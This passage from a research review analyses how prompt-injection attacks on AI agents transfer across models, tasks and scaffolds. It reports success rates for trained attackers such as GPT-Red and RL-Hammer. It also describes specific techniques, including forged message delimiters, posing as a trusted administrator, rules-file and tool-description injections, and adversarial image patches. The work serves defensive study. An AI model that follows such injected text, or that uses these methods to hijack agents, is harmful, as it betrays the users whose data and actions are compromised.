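| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | 32% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 7.3% | 3% |

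The attacker must have learned something in training that also works on models other than Terra. Before training, the same Qwen model never succeeded on five of the six models, and it succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on Muse-Spark-1.2. AgentDyn's standard handwritten template succeeded only on the SecOPD model, in 3.6% of cases.

Leaving out the GitHub cases lowers the attacker's success rate much more on some models than on others. It almost halves the rate on GLM-5.3-flash but hardly changes it on DeepSeek-v4-flash, where the attacker succeeds in nearly every case in every domain.

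The unseen models also vary in how much they differ from the training targets. GPT-6-Luna is a successor to GPT-5.6-Luna, one of those targets, and may have inherited some of that model's weaknesses. The other five come from different developers, so they are a better test of transfer between model families.

The attacker did as well on GPT-6-Luna as on Terra, and far better on two other models. As with the competition attacks, an attacker developed on a robust model seems to work on models that are easier to hijack. The attacker did much worse on Sol, even though Sol belongs to the same family as two of the training targets. The headline range of 22 to 95% excludes this result.

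No Claude model was among the targets. Damianakis and Psounis did test the *Climbing the Hill* attacker on Claude Haiku 5.5, where it succeeded in only 5 of 97 cases.

Changing the target's reasoning effort made little difference. On Terra, the attacker succeeded in 48.4% of cases at low effort and 43.6% at high effort.

### What ten attempts add

On GPT-6-Luna, 21.4% of individual injections succeeded. If all cases were equally hard and every attempt independent, at least one of ten would succeed in

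1 − (1 − 0.214)¹⁰ = 91% of cases

As on GPT-5.6-Terra, successes are concentrated in certain cases. At least one of the ten injections worked in 47.3% of cases, and in those cases about 45% of the injections worked (the overall success rate of 21.4% divided by 47.3%).

Differences between the three domains explain part of this. ASR@1 was 48.2% on the GitHub cases, 14.4% on daily life and 2.4% on shopping. If cases were equally hard within each domain, the same formula would give 99.9%, 79% and 22%, or about 67% overall. The remaining gap between 67% and 47% comes from differences between cases in the same domain.

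Some of those cases may be hard for any attacker, for example because the goal looks suspicious or the injection point is awkward. In others, the attacker may fail because it writes nearly the same paragraph every time, which makes ten attempts little better than one. A different attacker might break many of these cases. A tester who gets no success in ten attempts can't tell which explanation is right without trying another attacker.

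The concentration can also make ASR@1 and ASR@10 rank two models differently. GLM-5.3-flash and Gemini-3.6-flash have almost equal ASR@10 overall, but most of GLM's broken cases are GitHub cases, while Gemini's are spread fairly evenly.

### New tasks and further training

Yin and colleagues also tested their attackers on AgentDojo, which they had not used in training. Each attacker faced its own final target, so only the tasks changed. Within ten attempts, the Luna attacker succeeded in 72.5% of cases, compared with 87.5% against the same target on AgentDyn. The Terra attacker succeeded in 29.9%, compared with 45.0%.

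The Terra attacker succeeded with 57.1% of its injections on Slack tasks, compared with 3.4 to 8.1% in the other three suites. Hofer and colleagues' plain request also worked best on Slack tasks when tested on a small Qwen model, so these tasks may just be easy to hijack. AgentDyn is built on AgentDojo, so success on both benchmarks doesn't show that the attacker would work on very different software.

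*PISmith* provides more evidence on transfer to new tasks. An attacker trained on 100 examples from a single question-answering dataset also worked on 12 other benchmarks, with ASR@1 between 61% and 97%. The target model was Meta-SecAlign-8B in every test. The lowest rate was on a long-document task with an instruction to output only the answer.

On agent tasks, the attacker transferred better after broader training. An attacker trained on AgentDojo's Workspace suite succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of attempts across the whole benchmark. Adding AgentDyn's GitHub tasks to the training raised this to 52%, and ASR@10 from 38% to 75%. The second attacker also had more training data, so the gain may not be due to variety alone. Either way, the first result understated how vulnerable GPT-5-nano was.

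A trained attacker also has an advantage over stored text, because its owner can keep training it on a new target. Yin and colleagues trained the Terra attacker further on Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, again using only the GitHub cases. They then tested it, without more training, on Muse-Spark-1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to injections.

| Attacker | Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@1 / ASR@10 | Muse-Spark-1.3, ASR@1 / ASR@10 |
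|---|---|---|
| Trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra | 14.2% / 35.5% | 6.7% / 22.0% |
| Trained further on Muse-Spark-1.2 | 61.9% / 82.3% | 45.4% / 73.9% |

The update to version 1.3 cut the borrowed attacker's single-attempt success rate by about half, but the Muse-trained attacker's by only about a quarter. The new version would have seemed fairly robust if tested only with the borrowed attacker, but an attacker trained on the previous version broke almost three quarters of the cases, and about 69% in domains outside its training.

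### When the training targets are weaker

RL-Hammer's results show that transfer depends heavily on which model the attacker was trained on. Wen and colleagues trained separate attackers on different models and tested each one on the other models, using 100 test cases from InjecAgent. This benchmark is simpler than AgentDojo because the agent makes a single decision and has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use.

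| Trained on | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 11% | 0% | 4% | 36% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% | 0% | 24% | 8% | 77% |

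All the attackers also had Llama-3.1-8B as an easy training target.

The attacker trained only on Llama allows the best available comparison with gradient search, because Wen and colleagues ran GCG on the same benchmark. Their best transferred GCG injections succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1% on GPT-4o, compared with 2% and 0% for the Llama attacker. With 100 cases, those differences are noise, so the trained model's fluent text did no better than GCG's gibberish when both came from weak source models.

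Transfer from stronger to weaker models is again easier than the reverse. The attacker trained on GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, while the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-5. Robustness doesn't fully explain transfer, though, since the GPT-4o attacker succeeded three times as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash as the GPT-5 attacker did. A shared developer didn't help much in one case either. An attacker trained on GPT-5-mini succeeded 92% of the time on that model but never on GPT-5.

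For RL-Hammer, transferring the attacker model may differ little from transferring the injections it writes. Wen and colleagues report that each attacker tends to settle on one pattern, in some cases just fixed sentences before and after the attacker's goal, so one could reuse the template without the model. When they added a reward for variety, the attackers changed the capitalisation or added irrelevant questions but kept the same underlying trick. Their matrix is therefore close to a test of how well templates transfer.

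The *Climbing the Hill* attacker is harder to replace in this way because its injections restate the user's request. A template with one slot for the request and another for the goal might still achieve much of the attacker's success, but Yin and colleagues didn't test one.

### When fixed suffixes did better

In the only direct comparison between a trained attacker and fixed text, the fixed text transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on GPT-5-nano and compared it with suffixes that AutoInject had found on the same model. AutoInject also uses reinforcement learning, but it trains a small model separately for each pair of user task and attacker goal, and the transfer test uses only the resulting suffix.

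In the first test, the attacker's goal stayed the same and the user's request varied across 16 Banking tasks. The second test used eight pairs of a user request and an attacker goal, drawn from all four AgentDojo suites.

| Target | Banking: fixed suffixes | Banking: RL-Hammer | Eight pairs: fixed suffixes | Eight pairs: RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 22.9% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
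| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 0.0% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano (source) | Not reported | Not reported | 10.0% | 25.0% |

The suffixes did better than RL-Hammer on every new model, although most of the differences in the Banking test are too small to mean much. RL-Hammer did better only on the source model. Of the eight pairs there, it succeeded on the two from Banking and failed on the six from outside its training domain. It had no advantage on these new tasks, where a trained attacker should have its biggest one.

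However, RL-Hammer may not have had enough training. Chen and colleagues gave it 3,900 attempts, while Wen and colleagues' own recipe on InjecAgent uses about 99,000 on each target (310 training cases, eight injections per case and 40 passes through the data). Chen and colleagues also drew all of RL-Hammer's training tasks from Banking, and the PISmith results suggest that such narrow training is a serious handicap.

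The suffix results are odd too. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the suffixes succeeded 1.7% of the time in their home suite and 55.8% across the eight pairs. That difference must depend a lot on which eight pairs Chen and colleagues used. Many users would notice that something had gone wrong, because the agent completed only 6.7% of their own tasks under attack, compared with 50% normally.

Attacks using one nonsense word that recurs in the suffixes succeeded on up to 70 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues trace the word to examples in the attacker's prompt, so the attacker may not have learned it from GPT-5-nano. The comparison shows that a fixed suffix can beat a poorly trained attacker, but it provides little evidence about one trained as extensively as the *Climbing the Hill* attacker.

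### GPT-Red

GPT-Red goes furthest in varying the training targets, using a diverse group of defender models that were trained alongside it. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for valid attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working, which pushed GPT-Red towards new ones. OpenAI says the training used about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs, far more than was available to the academic groups.

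To test GPT-Red on new tasks, OpenAI built an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose scenarios and goals differ from those used in training. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and its announcement doesn't say how many attempts either side had. The human figure is also surprisingly low, given that participants in the public competition broke even the most robust model there, Claude Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). GPT-5.1 joined the human contest only in its second wave, so people probably had less time to find its weaknesses.

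The test is also better evidence of transfer to new tasks than to new models. The announcement doesn't say whether GPT-5.1 or a close relative was among the defenders in training. And unlike the frozen attacker in *Climbing the Hill*, GPT-Red reads the target's response and revises its attack, so it can adapt to an unfamiliar model. The 84% therefore measures how well a skilled attacker adapts, and its first drafts alone would presumably do worse.

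GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several turns of conversation and limited with injections hidden in images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI still relies on human testers for both.

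## What happens to an attack when the tools and software around the model change?

The same model can follow an injected instruction almost every time in one scaffold and never in another. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction to make an extra tool call in a tool's description and tested it in seven coding scaffolds, all running GLM-5.3-Flash. The model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Other comparisons have found smaller differences, and some attacks still work when the agent's environment changes. For example, OpenAI's GPT-Red developed attacks on a simulated vending-machine agent and then achieved all three of its goals on the real one.

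### One model in several scaffolds

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared two coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in *Your AI, My Shell*. They hid instructions in a file of coding rules, which developers often download from strangers, then asked the editor to refactor a project according to those rules. They built 314 injections by hand from a public library of security tests, using the same template with a different terminal command each time. They ran each injection once in every combination of model and editor.

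| Model | Success in Cursor | Success in GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Both models were easier to hijack in Cursor than in Copilot, but Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor and Claude was the more vulnerable in Copilot. In each editor, the difference between the models is slightly larger than sampling error would explain, although the results come from one codebase and one template. The test also stopped each run after 180 seconds, so a slow editor could look safer than it is.

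These are success rates for all 314 injections, not transfer rates, but they limit what the transfer rates can be. With Gemini, between 23% and 54% of the injections that worked in Cursor must also have worked in Copilot. The upper limit is 41.1 / 76.8, and the lower limit is above zero because the two success rates add up to more than 100%. With Claude, the range is 31% to 76%. So even with the model unchanged, at least 24% of the injections that worked in Cursor failed in Copilot.

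Kan and colleagues found a much larger gap. Their paper is mainly about malicious code in tool updates, but for comparison they also wrote a prompt injection and added it to the description of a text-cleaning tool. The injection told the model to make one extra call, for example to send a fake credential to a test server. In the other five coding tools, the model made the extra call in at most 22% of the tasks that ran.

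According to OpenCode's records, the model received both the instruction and the tools it needed, so OpenCode hadn't filtered out the instruction. Kan and colleagues suggest that each coding tool's own prompts and control loop affect whether the model treats the description as part of its normal procedure. They didn't vary these parts one at a time, so the cause is unknown.

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three personal-assistant frameworks. They wrote injections for three kinds of injection point and refined them repeatedly. They counted a case as a successful attack if the agent fully completed the harmful action in at least two of three runs.

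| Injection point | OpenClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | 55.0% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Email | 45.0% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Web page | 20.0% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| All | 40.0% | 48.6% | 45.8% |

The paper concludes that the choice of framework can shift the overall rate by 8.6 points and change which injection point is the most dangerous, but it has too little data to support either claim. The percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw are consistent with 24 cases per injection point, compared with 40 on OpenClaw, although the paper's total number of runs implies 40 on every framework. If there were 24, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.6-point difference runs from about −6 to 23 points, and email leads skill files on Nanobot by 15 successful attacks to 12. The missing cases may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

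### Tool names and arguments

An injection that names a tool depends on the target having that tool. If Nadia's provider renames the calendar tool, the garden centre's paragraph may still work, because the model can read the list of tools and find the one that adds entries. An injection that only describes the action can work with whatever tool the scaffold offers for it. Most of Liu and colleagues' injections described a task in neutral technical language, and the editor generated the command.

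An agent can also have a tool that its model cannot use. According to *kw-bench* (2026), which tested coding tools on real-world tasks, a model from another developer could not call some of the patch and search tools in OpenAI's Codex CLI, because those tools are built for the tool format of OpenAI's own models. An injection that needed one of those tools would fail with that model, even if the model tried to follow it.

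A model may make the tool call the attacker wants but get the arguments wrong. One of Kan and colleagues' injections told the model to overwrite a research note with a specified text. Claude Code overwrote the note in all 100 runs but used the specified text in only 23. Across all runs, the seven coding tools filled the note with the output of the user's own task instead 196 times. These runs count as failed attacks, although the user still loses the original note.

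An attacker can reduce both problems by choosing a goal close to the agent's current task. For example, an injection might make Nadia's assistant leave one message off its list of those that need a reply, which takes no extra tool call. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested injections of this kind in the AgentDojo benchmark. With one attempt, they made GPT-5.6 Sol produce the attacker's incorrect result 13.7% of the time, while injections with fixed goals succeeded 0.8% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 3.4% and 0.7%.

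Most of this advantage disappears when the nearby goal is harmful and not just incorrect. In that case, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 2.1%. An injection that borrows so much from one task is probably also harder to reuse on another, since a different request involves different tools and data.

### Message delimiters

Fake delimiters imitate the markers that a scaffold puts between messages, which usually follow a format specific to the model. *ChatInject* (2025) measured how much this imitation helps attacks on InjecAgent. With Qwen-3, ordinary injections succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 39.4% for those that imitated the model's message format. For injections written as a multi-turn conversation, the imitation raised the success rate from 10.7% to 65.9%.

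This kind of attack relies on the scaffold passing the forged markers to the model intact. If Nadia's provider strips them from incoming email, the model receives only the remaining text, and the success rate would presumably fall towards that of an ordinary injection.

Many scaffolds also add their own markers. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode puts reminders to the model inside special tags, while OpenHands uses a different set of tags to mark roles. Because OpenCode's code is public, an attacker can copy its format exactly. The copied tags might look out of place in OpenHands, even if both agents use the same model.

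### The injection point and the text around it

In OpenClaw, injections in skill files worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost three times as often as injections in web pages. The two kinds of injection were also worded differently, so the gap can't be attributed to location alone. But skill-file injections worked more often on all five models that Wei and colleagues tested in OpenClaw, which would be expected if agents are meant to follow their skill files.

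An injection's exact position within a file seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues varied 20 injections in Cursor. When they moved the injections, 17 still worked, and when they reworded them slightly, 19 did. When they removed parts of the framing, such as the reason given for running the command, at most one did. Changing the user's request made little difference, because Cursor found and read the rules file whether or not the user mentioned it. For each of five requests, 17 to 19 injections worked.

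Text elsewhere in the agent's context can make an injection more believable. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight data-theft cases in which the workspace contained the names of the user's colleagues. The agent leaked all 40 planted secrets. When they replaced the names with job titles and kept the attack content the same, it leaked 19. They think the agent had been checking senders against the names it knew. A garden centre that knew the name of Nadia's manager could use it in an injection, but that injection would be less convincing in anyone else's inbox.

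An attack's success can also depend on what the user asked for. In three cases with similar web pages, Claude refused two injections phrased as commands but accepted one phrased as a statement of fact and copied it into a report for a senior manager. The user had asked for the report, so the attacker only had to supply a false finding. Three cases are too few to establish a rule about phrasing.

### The system prompt and the conversation history

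A system prompt may already forbid what the attacker wants. *Harness Engineering* reports that OpenCode's prompt tells the agent not to commit code unless the user asks, while OpenHands' prompt gives instructions for committing and restricts only later steps, such as pushing the code to a shared server. An injection that asks for a commit therefore contradicts OpenCode's prompt but is consistent with OpenHands'. Parts of OpenCode's prompt also depend on the model it runs, so switching models in OpenCode changes some of the scaffold as well.

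Scaffolds also differ in how much history they show the model. *kw-bench* measured how much tool output four coding tools fed back to the model over a run. The total ranged from 277,000 characters in a minimal tool called micro-cc to 6.78 million in Claude Code, with OpenCode near the bottom at 291,000. This difference can't explain why Kan and colleagues' injection worked in Claude Code and failed in OpenCode, because their tasks needed only one ordinary tool call and so had little history.

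In longer tasks, the added history could help or hurt an attacker, because the injection stays in the model's context for more calls but makes up a smaller share of it. In *kw-bench*, Claude Code read one PDF as a series of page images and sent them to the model again with every later call, so an injection in that PDF would have reached the model repeatedly, as an image. These effects are speculative because *kw-bench* didn't test any attacks.

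Wei and colleagues varied the length of the conversation in eight financial cases. When it increased from 10 turns to 64, the attack success rate rose from 50.0% to 77.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 75.0% to 95.0% against GPT-5.1. They attribute the increase to the agent learning more about the workplace and trusting it more. However, the last 16 turns of the full conversation all ask for documents that could contain the stolen data, so the shorter versions may just have given the agent fewer chances to leak it.

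### Confirmation steps and filters

If the scaffold asks the user to approve an action, an attack has to get past the user as well as the model. OpenAI says its Atlas browser agent is designed to ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Nadia would probably reject a request to add "Water the ferns" to her calendar, but she might approve the wrong time for a meeting she had asked the assistant to schedule. Users may therefore also be more likely to approve an attack that stays close to their task.

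The comparisons of coding tools don't measure the effect of requiring user approval. Liu and colleagues turned the requirement off, and Kan and colleagues had their test software approve requests automatically. The attacks would probably succeed less often against users who read every request.

Filtering had a large effect in at least one test of older models. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tried several defences on seven models from 2023, which answered questions using retrieved documents. A content filter reduced the average attack success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%, so 56% of the original rate remained. With all three layers of defence, the rate fell to 8.7%. The filter more than halved the success rate of data-theft attacks but cut that of attacks that worked across contexts by only about a quarter. A filter can therefore change which attacks look most effective,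 as well as how many succeed. These rates are weak evidence about current agents, or about attackers who revise their text to get past the filter.

Some restrictions don't block the action the attacker wants. NemoClaw adds controls on network traffic and file access to OpenClaw, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no harder to hijack in NemoClaw than in OpenClaw. In many of Wei and colleagues' cases, the attack succeeds if a planted value or a secret appears in an email draft. Blocking network traffic doesn't stop the agent from writing that draft.

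### From a simulated vending machine to the real one

OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas tests a candidate injection on a simulated agent, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the text several times before choosing a final version. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's access to its agent's reasoning.

Wallace and colleagues tried the approach on Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs, an outside company, built Vendy, which talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make Vendy order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After testing many messages in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine. The attack used forged metadata to make its message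 appear to come from a trusted administrator.

GPT-Red received a description of the system and could see the simulated agent's tool calls, but it had incomplete knowledge of the real agent's model and scaffold. In its announcement, OpenAI says that the simulation "closely mirrors" the real deployment, but gives no measure of how closely. If the simulation used the same model, system prompt and tools as the real Vendy, GPT-Red could make up for its incomplete knowledge by learning through trial and error what worked against them. An outsider would have to guess these details to build a simulation.

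The attack also exploited this particular business's setup, in which Vendy takes messages from customers and evidently gives administrators more authority, so an attacker could pose as an administrator. Because customers talk to the agent directly, the test is closer to a user attacking a shop assistant than to a stranger hiding text in Nadia's newsletter.

The result shows that an attack can move from a simulation to a live agent, but not how often this happens, because it comes from one deployment. The three goals aren't independent tests, since an agent that treats the attacker as an administrator may well carry out all three. One success in one deployment is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Calculating a transfer rate would also require knowing how many attacks worked in the simulation but failed on the real machine. The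 announcement doesn't report that number or how many messages GPT-Red sent to the live agent.

### Ten data-theft tasks in Codex CLI

Wallace and colleagues also had GPT-Red attack a Codex CLI agent running GPT-5.4 mini, in ten data-theft scenarios that they had kept out of its training. They compared it with GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. Each attacker had three runs and could choose the order of the scenarios and apply lessons from one to the next within a run. The two did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful injections in the harder ones. The paper plots these results against the amount of text the attackers generated but doesn't give a final success rate.

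This experiment tests adaptation more than transfer. GPT-Red developed its attacks against the Codex agent itself and could learn from its failures, so no finished attack had to keep working after a change of scaffold. GPT-Red's training had also included coding tasks modelled on the way people use Codex, so the scaffold wasn't entirely unfamiliar.

### Images that hijack screen-reading agents

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked such agents with images that look harmless to people. The agents' scaffold includes a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements and describes them in text. A model reads the marked screenshot and the text, then writes code that the scaffold runs.

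The attack uses gradient search to slightly change the pixels in a patch that covers about a seventh of the screen, such as part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. The search continues until the model is almost certain to output a particular malicious program. Aichberger and colleagues made some patches for a single prompt and screen, and others for every combination of 12 prompts and 12 screens. The table shows how often the model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, reproduced the program exactly. The ranges cover two malicious programs, two places for the patch and two temperature settings.

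| What changed after the search | Patch for one prompt and screen | Patch for many prompts and screens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31 to 100% | Not reported separately |
| Screen only | 0% | Not reported separately |
| Prompt and screen | Not reported | 75 to 100% |
| Prompt, screen and parser | Not reported | 24 to 98% |

A patch made for one screen stopped working as soon as the desktop icons moved or different posts appeared around it. Searching for a patch across many screens fixed this, just as searching across many tasks made GCG's text injections more robust. But the new screens were fairly similar to the old ones, because the icons never covered the patch and the post containing it always came first in the feed.

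The patches also still worked after some changes in the agent's history. Aichberger and colleagues asked the agent to summarise a social media site that took one to ten steps to reach. When the agent then saw a patch on a new screen, the attack succeeded 38 to 67% of the time.

A new model was a much bigger obstacle. Aichberger and colleagues made one patch for three Llama 3.2 models, and it worked at least nine times out of ten on each, including with new prompts and screens. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, even though they had used the instruction-tuned version to make the patch. The patch made the fourth model only slightly more likely to output the malicious program. Earlier studies of image attacks had found the same limitation.

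Images that contain readable instructions may transfer differently. GPT-Red used an image generator to produce a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. This attack needs a model that can read the receipt and trusts the text on it, so it doesn't depend on one model's response to particular pixels. Testing the same receipts on several models would show whether they transfer better than the patches.

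## Why do some attacks transfer and others fail?

Differences in attack strength and model robustness could explain much of the pattern in the transfer results. These differences alone make attacks transfer better from robust models to weak ones than in the other direction, even if the models share no particular flaw. But they can't explain why one attacker sometimes finds the first of two models easier to hijack while another finds the second easier, so models must also differ in the kinds of attack they resist. Work on models' internals suggests that models identify who wrote a text partly by how it sounds, which lets an attacker imitate a trusted source. This may be one reason the same techniques work on many models.

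### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks differ in strength and models in robustness | An attack that breaks a robust model also breaks weaker ones | Two attacks rank the same two models in opposite orders |
| Models share a weakness in telling instructions from data | Attacks that exploit it work across unrelated developers | The same text misleads one model about its source but not another |
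| Related models inherit weaknesses through common training or formats | Attacks transfer better to a relative than to an unrelated model of equal robustness | The two transfer rates are equal |
| Some attacks need capabilities that the target lacks | Some attacks on capable models fail on less capable ones | The target can read the injection and do what it asks, but still ignores it |

More than one of these can be true. A shared weakness, for example, might be what makes an attack strong.

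### Strength and robustness

Suppose an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the target's robustness. Testers try three attacks, with strengths 1, 2 and 4, on a weak model with robustness 0 and a robust model with robustness 3. They then replay the successful attacks.

| Attacks collected from | Success on the weak model | Success on the robust model |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model (strengths 1, 2 and 4) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
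| The robust model (strength 4) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The transfer rate is 33% from the weak model to the robust one and 100% in the other direction. The robust model's collection looks better only because the two weaker attacks failed on that model and were left out. The same selection affects replays on other targets. On a third model with robustness 1.5, two of the three attacks collected on the weak model succeed, and so does the only attack collected on the robust model.

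Real attacks don't work every time. The Rasch model, which statisticians use to relate students' abilities to the difficulty of exam questions, allows for this by making success a matter of probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength − robustness))

If the strengths and robustness stay the same and attacks enter each collection in proportion to how often they succeed, the transfer rate is about 40% from the weak model to the robust one and 93% from the robust model to the weak one. Attacks collected from the robust model succeed again on that model about 55% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they look much like the results of the second public competition, where rerunning attacks on the same model also gave unreliable results.

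Dziemian and colleagues interpret the competition's asymmetry differently, suggesting that attacks on robust models exploit "more fundamental vulnerabilities in instruction following", while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies. That may be true, but the asymmetry doesn't show it, because a statistical model that assigns each attack a single number produces the same pattern.

The Rasch model also predicts real results fairly well, at least for chatbots. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) fitted it to the responses of 50 chat models to 2,622 jailbreak prompts, then used it to predict the overall success rate on 29 other models. Based on a new model's responses to only five prompts, the predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Adding information about which models gave similar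 responses reduced the error to 10.8 points. This improvement is still consistent with the one-number model, because five responses give a noisy estimate of robustness, and similar models may have similar robustness.

In chat models, strength may correspond to something measurable. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used gradient search to find 10,000 suffixes on each of four small or older models. They studied the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Suffixes transferred better when they pushed the activations further away from this direction, and requests less aligned with it to begin with were easier to jailbreak. The size of the push therefore acts like strength, and the request's initial alignment acts like robustness.

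This may matter less for agents. Nadia's assistant needs to detect that the request for a "Water the ferns" entry came from a newsletter. It has no reason to refuse the entry as harmful, since the entry would be fine if Nadia had asked for it herself.

### Where one number is not enough

The strength model can't account for a pair of attacks where one breaks model A but not model B and the other breaks B but not A. The first result implies that B is more robust and the second implies that A is, so no single robustness score for each model can fit both.

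Two of the attackers that Wen and colleagues trained had opposite results on the same pair of targets. The one trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B did better on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on GPT-4o (36% against 11%), while the one trained on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did far better on GPT-4o (63% against 6%). Neither had trained on either target, and the differences are far too large to be chance. The attacker trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same results as the GPT-5 attacker, so a shared developer may not be why the GPT-5 attacker did well on GPT-4o.

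Chat models also differ in which harmful requests are hardest to jailbreak, though less sharply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) counted how many attempts each request needed before a jailbreak worked. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models, and some of the difference is probably noise. But a model with a defence called circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others, so that defence seems to change which requests are hard as well as how hard they are.

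Even one model may need more than one robustness score. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps the chat model and the jailbreak text fixed, varies the context, and concludes that the success rate in one standard context can be an incomplete measure of robustness. The comparison of coding editors showed something similar for agents, with Gemini easier to hijack than Claude in Cursor but harder in Copilot.

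One extension is to give each model several robustness scores. Damianakis and Psounis describe a model's handling of text as a sequence of decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises it as an instruction, weighs the reasons to comply, judges the situation and chooses a form of response. An attack could succeed by subverting any of these steps. Forged messages will work better on a model that is bad at attributing text, and claims of urgency will work better on one that is easily swayed by reasons. Damianakis and Psounis present the sequence as a simplification, though they cite interpretability studies that support parts of it.

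The competition's rankings of techniques differ somewhat between model families, but they are too noisy to test this extension. Hofer and colleagues' tree search provides a better example. Generic claims of authority worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5, though this could just mean that such claims are weak attacks. Showing that the two models have different weaknesses would require a technique that works better on GPT-5 than on Qwen3-4B.

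### Similar representations

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines whether attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways. The researchers tested 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, but no agents. They ran each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times on every model. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it met the harmful request, and a prompt's strength on a model was its average score there.

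One study measured how similar models were by giving them all the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording their internal activations. For each prompt, it found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. Two models counted as similar if these sets of prompts overlapped a lot.

They then estimated the probability that a jailbreak that succeeded on the target had scored higher on the source than one that failed. If a jailbreak's strength were a single number that applied to every model, this probability should be high for every pair of models, because a more robust target would block more attacks without changing their ranking. Instead, the probability rose with the similarity of the models. Some dissimilar pairs also had high values, but no very similar pair had a low one.

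The relationship between model similarity and transfer is the best evidence that transfer depends on the pair of models, although similarity may not be the cause. Very small models often give poor answers even when they comply, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to safety. Similar models may also have similar abilities. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but there were only six of them, or 15 pairs.

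Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change the similarity directly by training a student model to imitate a teacher from another family on 52,000 harmless prompts. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred better to the teacher after this training. So did new suffixes optimised on the student.

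Selection could explain part of this improvement. The student was also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training. If these refusals made the student more robust, the jailbreaks that still worked on it would be stronger on average and would transfer better for that reason alone. Training another student on the refusals alone would show how much imitating the teacher contributed.

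### Text that sounds like the user

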